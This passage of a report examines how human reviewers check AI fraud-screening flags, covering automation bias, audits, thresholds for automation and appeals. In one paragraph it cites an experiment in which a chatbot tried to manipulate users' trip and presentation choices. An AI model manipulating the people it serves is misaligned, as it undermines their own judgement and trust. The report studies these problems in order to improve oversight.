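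*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found a more serious weakness, which is that some people who first judge a case correctly on their own change their answer after seeing a wrong AI assessment. In the experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases from witness statements, with help from a fictitious AI that was wrong about the last case. Of those who judged before seeing the AI's assessment, 66% got that case right, compared with 37% of those who judged afterwards. When both groups then had to confirm or change their answers with the assessment in view, only 43% of the first group and 34% of the second were right, a difference that could easily be chance. Few people simply adopted the AI's answer. Nearly half of all participants chose a "medium" probability of guilt, as if to compromise. A second experiment, with 260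 people and nine cases, had much the same result.

An early judgement may therefore protect the claimant only if it still affects the decision after the reviewer has seen the score. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a third party should settle disagreements between the person and the AI. In fraud screening this could be expensive, because a perfect reviewer would disagree with 1,980 of the 2,580 flags. It would be cheaper to refer only the cases where the reviewer decided to pay, then switched to a refusal after seeing the score.

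Later research has not settled how well cognitive forcing works. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies that gave people only part of an explanation so that they would engage with the problem. This reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions, but a full explanation reduced it more. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, notes that forcing has made automation bias worse in some studies.

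### Reasons that don't rest on the score

To stop reviewers from counting the model's evidence twice, an agency can require them to support every refusal with at least one piece of evidence other than the score and the data behind it, and to say where they found it. A letter from the bank saying that the account belongs to someone else would be enough, but "high risk" would not.

Requiring people to write something doesn't necessarily make them think. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 150 people planned a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate their choices. Without warnings, they followed its manipulative recommendations 72% of the time. Warnings during the conversation reduced this to 54%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, there was no detectable benefit over having no warning. Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment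 could have missed a modest effect, and resisting a chatbot is a different task from judging whether a claim is fraudulent.

The rule therefore probably helps because reviewers must cite evidence, rather than because they must write down a reason. A supervisor can open the cited record and check whether it supports the refusal. If the reviewer can't find a record that supports refusing, he has to pay, which puts the burden of proof on the agency.

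Requiring extra paperwork for each refusal takes time. A reviewer who clears 80% of the honest claims in the queue and upholds 90% of the frauds refuses 936 claims, so five extra minutes on each would add 78 hours. Reviewers may also learn to paste in stock phrases. The agency should not require the same paperwork for both decisions, or require it only for clearing a claim, because either rule would make refusal the easier choice. A system that asks for reasons only when a reviewer disagrees with the model follows the second rule.

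### Cases with known answers

An agency can measure how often its reviewers refuse honest people by mixing seeded cases into the queue so that they look like live cases. Seeded cases are closed files whose true answer the agency has already established.

Seeded cases can also show whether the evidence affects the outcome. The agency could prepare two versions of a high-scoring file, one with a bank letter that clears the claimant and one without it, and give them to comparable groups of reviewers. If both groups refuse the claim equally often, the letter made no difference to their decisions.

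Airport software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags and records whether the screener notices them. The experiments with the online retailer's analysts also used past payments with known outcomes. These experiments show that an organisation can measure its reviewers this way, but not that regular measurement improves their decisions.

A few dozen seeded files are enough to find serious problems. If a reviewer clears 30 of 40 honest seeded files, his true rate is probably between about 62% and 88%. That is enough to distinguish him from a reviewer who clears 20%, but not from one who clears 80%. Seeding one file for every 20 flags would add 129 files, or about 21 hours of review at ten minutes each. Finding files with reliable answers is harder. If the agency uses old refusals that nobody rechecked, it will train its reviewers to repeat past mistakes.

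### What random audits can justify

An agency can estimate how many fraudulent claims it pays and how many honest people it refuses by sending a random sample of approvals and refusals to an auditor who sees neither the score nor the first decision. The sample should also include flagged cases that reviewers cleared.

Deng makes such audits the basis for deciding what a system may do without a reviewer. In his framework, published in August 2026, two thresholds create score bands for automatic approval, review and automatic blocking. The organisation limits errors to, say, 2% fraud among approvals and 5% honest customers among blocks. It then audits events at random and waits for their labels, the confirmed outcomes. It may automate a band only if:

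highest plausible error rate from the audits + (allowed change per period × average age of the evidence) ≤ error limit

The allowance for change matters because fraudsters adapt, and even the latest labels describe past events. Reviewers continue to handle every band that fails the test.

If the audits find no errors at all, the number needed is:

log(accepted risk of a wrong authorisation) ÷ log(1 − error limit + allowance for age)

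With an error limit of 5% and an accepted risk of 5%, the organisation needs 59 audits if conditions never change. It needs 99 if the evidence is old enough to require an allowance of two percentage points, and 299 if the allowance is four points. Once the allowance reaches the error limit, no number of audits is enough. In practice the organisation needs more audits, because it tests many thresholds over many periods and has to divide the accepted risk among all those tests.

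In one period of Deng's online shopping data, for example, the system had 6,643 completed audits, which had found 85 frauds, or 1.3%. With no allowance for change, the highest plausible fraud rate was 1.9%, just under the 2% limit. The system therefore approved 2,777 of the 3,267 new payments and left 490 to analysts. People also had to audit 308 of the approved payments, so they handled 798 in total. Of the approved payments, 1.5% turned out to be fraudulent.

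Under this arrangement, an audit takes an analyst's time now, but its label may later help justify automating a wider band and so reduce review. When Deng audited 5% of the shopping payments, people had to handle 27% of all payments. Auditing 10% reduced this to 23%, but auditing 20% raised it to just under 30%, and auditing 30% raised it to 38%, because the additional audits took more work than they saved.

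The benefit shrinks when labels arrive late. In data on blockchain transactions, the share that the system could handle alone fell from 75% with immediate labels to 42% when labels arrived seven periods late. The longest delay tested was seven days for the shopping payments and seven hours for a set of card payments, while real disputes often take weeks.

These results come from old public data sets with simulated audits and delays, not from a live fraud operation with real analysts making decisions. Deng also ran a stress test on synthetic account applications. He expected the largest allowance for change to send every case back to review, but 99% stayed automated. The most fragile part is the allowance, which the organisation has to choose without being able to measure future change. In one test of conditions that were slightly too risky to automate, automation was wrongly authorised at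 most 4% of the time with a correct allowance, but up to 61% of the time with an allowance half that size.

### Fewer flags than reviewers can handle

A simple rule ties the number of flags to the time reviewers have:

maximum flags = reviewer hours × 60 ÷ minutes needed per flag

Three reviewers who each work 35 hours a week can examine 630 flags a week at ten minutes per flag. If the model produces 2,580 flags a week, the agency has to hire more reviewers or raise the threshold for flagging a case. It must not automatically refuse the cases reviewers don't have time to examine, or cut the time spent on each case.

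A limit based on an average week won't be enough. In Deng's shopping data, people handled 24% of payments on average, but an organisation with capacity for 30% would still have had too many cases to review in about one period in eleven. In the card data, where the average was 46%, the same capacity would have fallen short more than half the time. His figures don't account for how long each case takes, so the real peaks could be worse.

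Under the limit, more fraudulent claims go through unexamined. A minister may find that hard to defend, but the agency was not really examining those claims before. Time also helps only if reviewers have the skill to use it, which HMRC's temporary staff lacked.

### Making it as safe to clear a claim as to refuse it

Some reviewers can refuse a claim alone but need permission to clear it. The remedy is to let them clear claims without permission. If the agency wants a second opinion, it should require one for refusals.

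Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, a system that Catalan prisons use to predict whether inmates will reoffend. Officials who change a risk rating need another person to validate the change. They disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. This doesn't prove that the validation rule discourages them from disagreeing, because the 3.2% covers all ratings, including low ones that may usually be right, and officials may not know how often the high ratings are wrong. The Pennsylvania screeners rejected many marks despite a similar rule, so whether supervisors readily agree probably matters more than the rule.

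If reviewers can clear claims on their own, a careless or corrupt one could pay fraudsters. Random audits of cleared claims can deter this without making every honest claimant wait for a supervisor.

Authority won't help much if the reviewer is held accountable only for the frauds he lets through. The reviewer described earlier refuses 936 claims, 396 of them honest, and clears 1,644, 60 of them fraudulent. An agency that audits 100 of his clearances will find about four mistakes and conclude that he is doing well. If it also audits 100 of his refusals, it will find about 42 mistakes. Managers should therefore audit both kinds of decision, discuss the results at the same meeting and consider both when they assess his work.

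Accountability seems to reduce over-reliance in general, but researchers haven't shown that it reduces wrongful refusals in fraud work. The measure doubles the auditing in this example. It may also force the agency to repay people who never complained, so managers might resist it.

### Notice before the money stops

An agency that now stops payments before it investigates could first tell the claimant what looks wrong, give her an easy way to reply, and keep paying her until a reviewer has considered the reply. If she doesn't answer, the agency should try to reach her another way before it draws any conclusion.

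Notifying claimants also helps the reviewer, because their replies may contain evidence that the model lacked. HMRC and DWP have both moved toward giving notice, but neither ran an experiment, so the effect on accuracy is uncertain.

A month's notice also means the agency pays some fraudsters for longer. If every claim in the queue is worth £100 a month, the agency would pay £60,000 to the 600 fraudsters, while the 1,980 honest people would keep £198,000 they would otherwise go without. That is worthwhile for a small regular benefit, since the agency can stop later payments and try to recover earlier ones. For a bank transfer, a short hold and an immediate phone call would be more sensible, because a criminal could move the money out of the account within minutes.

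### What a single case can't show

Even a reviewer with time and authority can't see from his own queue that the model refers some age groups far more often than others.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish oversight of individual cases from oversight of the system. In real-time oversight, a person corrects a single output before it does harm. In systemic oversight, staff examine results over days or weeks and may retrain the model or change how people work with it. They also include a compliance layer, in which officers enforce the law and contracts.

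In fraud screening, a reviewer who keeps clearing the same kind of claimant would report it, and the staff who oversee the system would check the pattern against audits and adjust the risk-score threshold. The reviewer needs the claimant's documents and the authority to pay the claim, while the oversight staff need totals by group, audited outcomes and the authority to change or stop the model. If an agency makes reviewers solely responsible for the model's fairness, they can't do the job because they lack the oversight staff's information and authority.

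Gaube and colleagues also list what people need to intervene, including skill, willingness, permission and an action that is feasible in the time available. The framework came out of a research seminar, and they tried its planning template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but not on fraud. In the hiring example, the template revealed a risk that two people formally responsible for oversight would each leave it to the other. The template can therefore expose a badly designed process, but these examples don't show that using it leads organisations to make fewer wrong decisions.

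### Four measures to monitor

An agency can monitor its reviewers with four measures, provided that its auditors work independently of the score.

| Measure | Formula | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Override gap | 1 − audited precision − override rate | A result well above zero |
| Effect of the score | Refusal rate with the score shown − refusal rate with it hidden | A large effect that falls mainly on honest people |
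| Time per case | Median minutes per refusal, and share of refusals below a set minimum | Refusals too quick for anyone to have checked outside records |
| Reversal rate on appeal | Refusals reversed ÷ appeals decided | A high rate, or few appeals |

The reviewer who wrongly refuses 396 people has an override gap of only 13% of flags, or about 336 people, because the 60 frauds he wrongly clears offset 60 of the wrongful refusals. The agency can use audits to measure more directly what share of honest people he clears.

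Logging whether the reviewer opened a record that the model had not used is more informative than logging how long the review took. Review time is easy to record, but a long review may only mean that the file stayed open during lunch, and a few seconds may be enough to resolve an obvious typing error.

Appeals reveal only the mistakes that people contest. If 40 of the 936 refused claimants appeal and 30 win, the reversal rate is an alarming 75%, but the appeals have corrected fewer than 8% of the 396 wrongful refusals. If nobody appealed, the agency would have no reversals, and all 396 wrongful refusals would stand.

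### Hiding the score at random

An agency can learn how much the score influences its reviewers by hiding it in a random half of cases. Suppose it does this for 2,000 flagged claims. The same reviewers handle both halves with the same time per case. Independent auditors later determine whether each claim was fraudulent and find 230 frauds in each half.

| | Score shown | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|
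| Flags reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Frauds refused | 210 of 230 (91%) | 195 of 230 (85%) |
| Honest claims refused | 240 of 770 (31%) | 155 of 770 (20%) |
| Total refused | 450 (45%) | 350 (35%) |

Showing reviewers the score raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about four points. The score clearly influenced the reviewers, but the increase alone doesn't show that it harmed anyone, because the score could have prompted them to find real evidence of fraud.

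According to the audits, reviewers who saw the score stopped 15 more frauds but refused 85 more honest people, nearly six for each additional fraud stopped. The agency should hide the score unless it thinks a missed fraud is nearly six times as bad as a wrongful refusal. The estimated increase in honest people refused is fairly precise, at 7 to 15 percentage points. The estimated increase in frauds stopped ranges from less than 1 point to 12, so the true number of honest people refused per additional fraud stopped could be lower or much higher.

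Auditing all 2,000 claims might be too expensive. If the auditors examined 300 random claims from each half and found the same proportions, they could still detect the harm to honest people, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points, but they could no longer tell whether the score helped catch fraud.

Reviewers in this test still know that every claim in the queue was flagged, even when they can't see its score. To measure the effect of that knowledge, the agency would have to add control cases. It should not show reviewers false scores on live claims, because a claimant could lose money as a result, but it could use closed files for that experiment.

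### When open automation may be better

If these measures are too expensive, an agency might do better to admit that its decisions are automated and have its reviewers work on appeals instead. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people have responsibility but no power to prevent harm. Admitting the automation would remove that illusion. Claimants would know they were challenging an automated decision, and the agency could no longer blame reviewers for errors they had no time to find.

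Open automation with appeals can also clear more honest people than human review does. A reviewer who overrides 5% of the flags in the example clears at most 129 of the 1,980 honest people. Suppose instead that the system refuses every flagged claim, 30% of the honest people appeal, and 90% of those appeals succeed. About 535 honest people would then be paid, roughly four times as many. At that success rate, appeals would clear more honest people than this reviewer if more than about 7% of them appealed. To match a good reviewer who clears 80% of honest claims, about 89% would have to appeal.

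This comparison leaves out the time people spend waiting for payment. People whom a reviewer clears may never miss a payment, while those who win an appeal go unpaid until they win, and many honest people may never appeal. An appeal right is therefore strong only if the agency explains the refusal, accepts a phone call as an appeal, and keeps paying where it can until a person has decided. The agency still needs staff who can judge a claim, and they may lose that skill if the system handles all the ordinary cases.

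Kandikatla and Radeljić consider financial fraud detection suitable for automation under human supervision, but they reserve that arrangement for low-risk systems. Supervised automation fits a brief hold on a card payment, which the customer can lift within a minute by confirming the payment on her phone, but not an accusation of fraud, which is much harder to undo.

The technical evidence also supports automatic approval far more than automatic refusal. Of the three sets of past transactions that Deng studied, only the blockchain data ever justified automatic blocking under his limits. If an agency's flags are right 23% of the time, blocking everyone it flags would be wrong 77% of the time, far above his 5% limit. An agency without the resources to review those flags properly would do less harm by flagging fewer people than by openly refusing everyone it flags.
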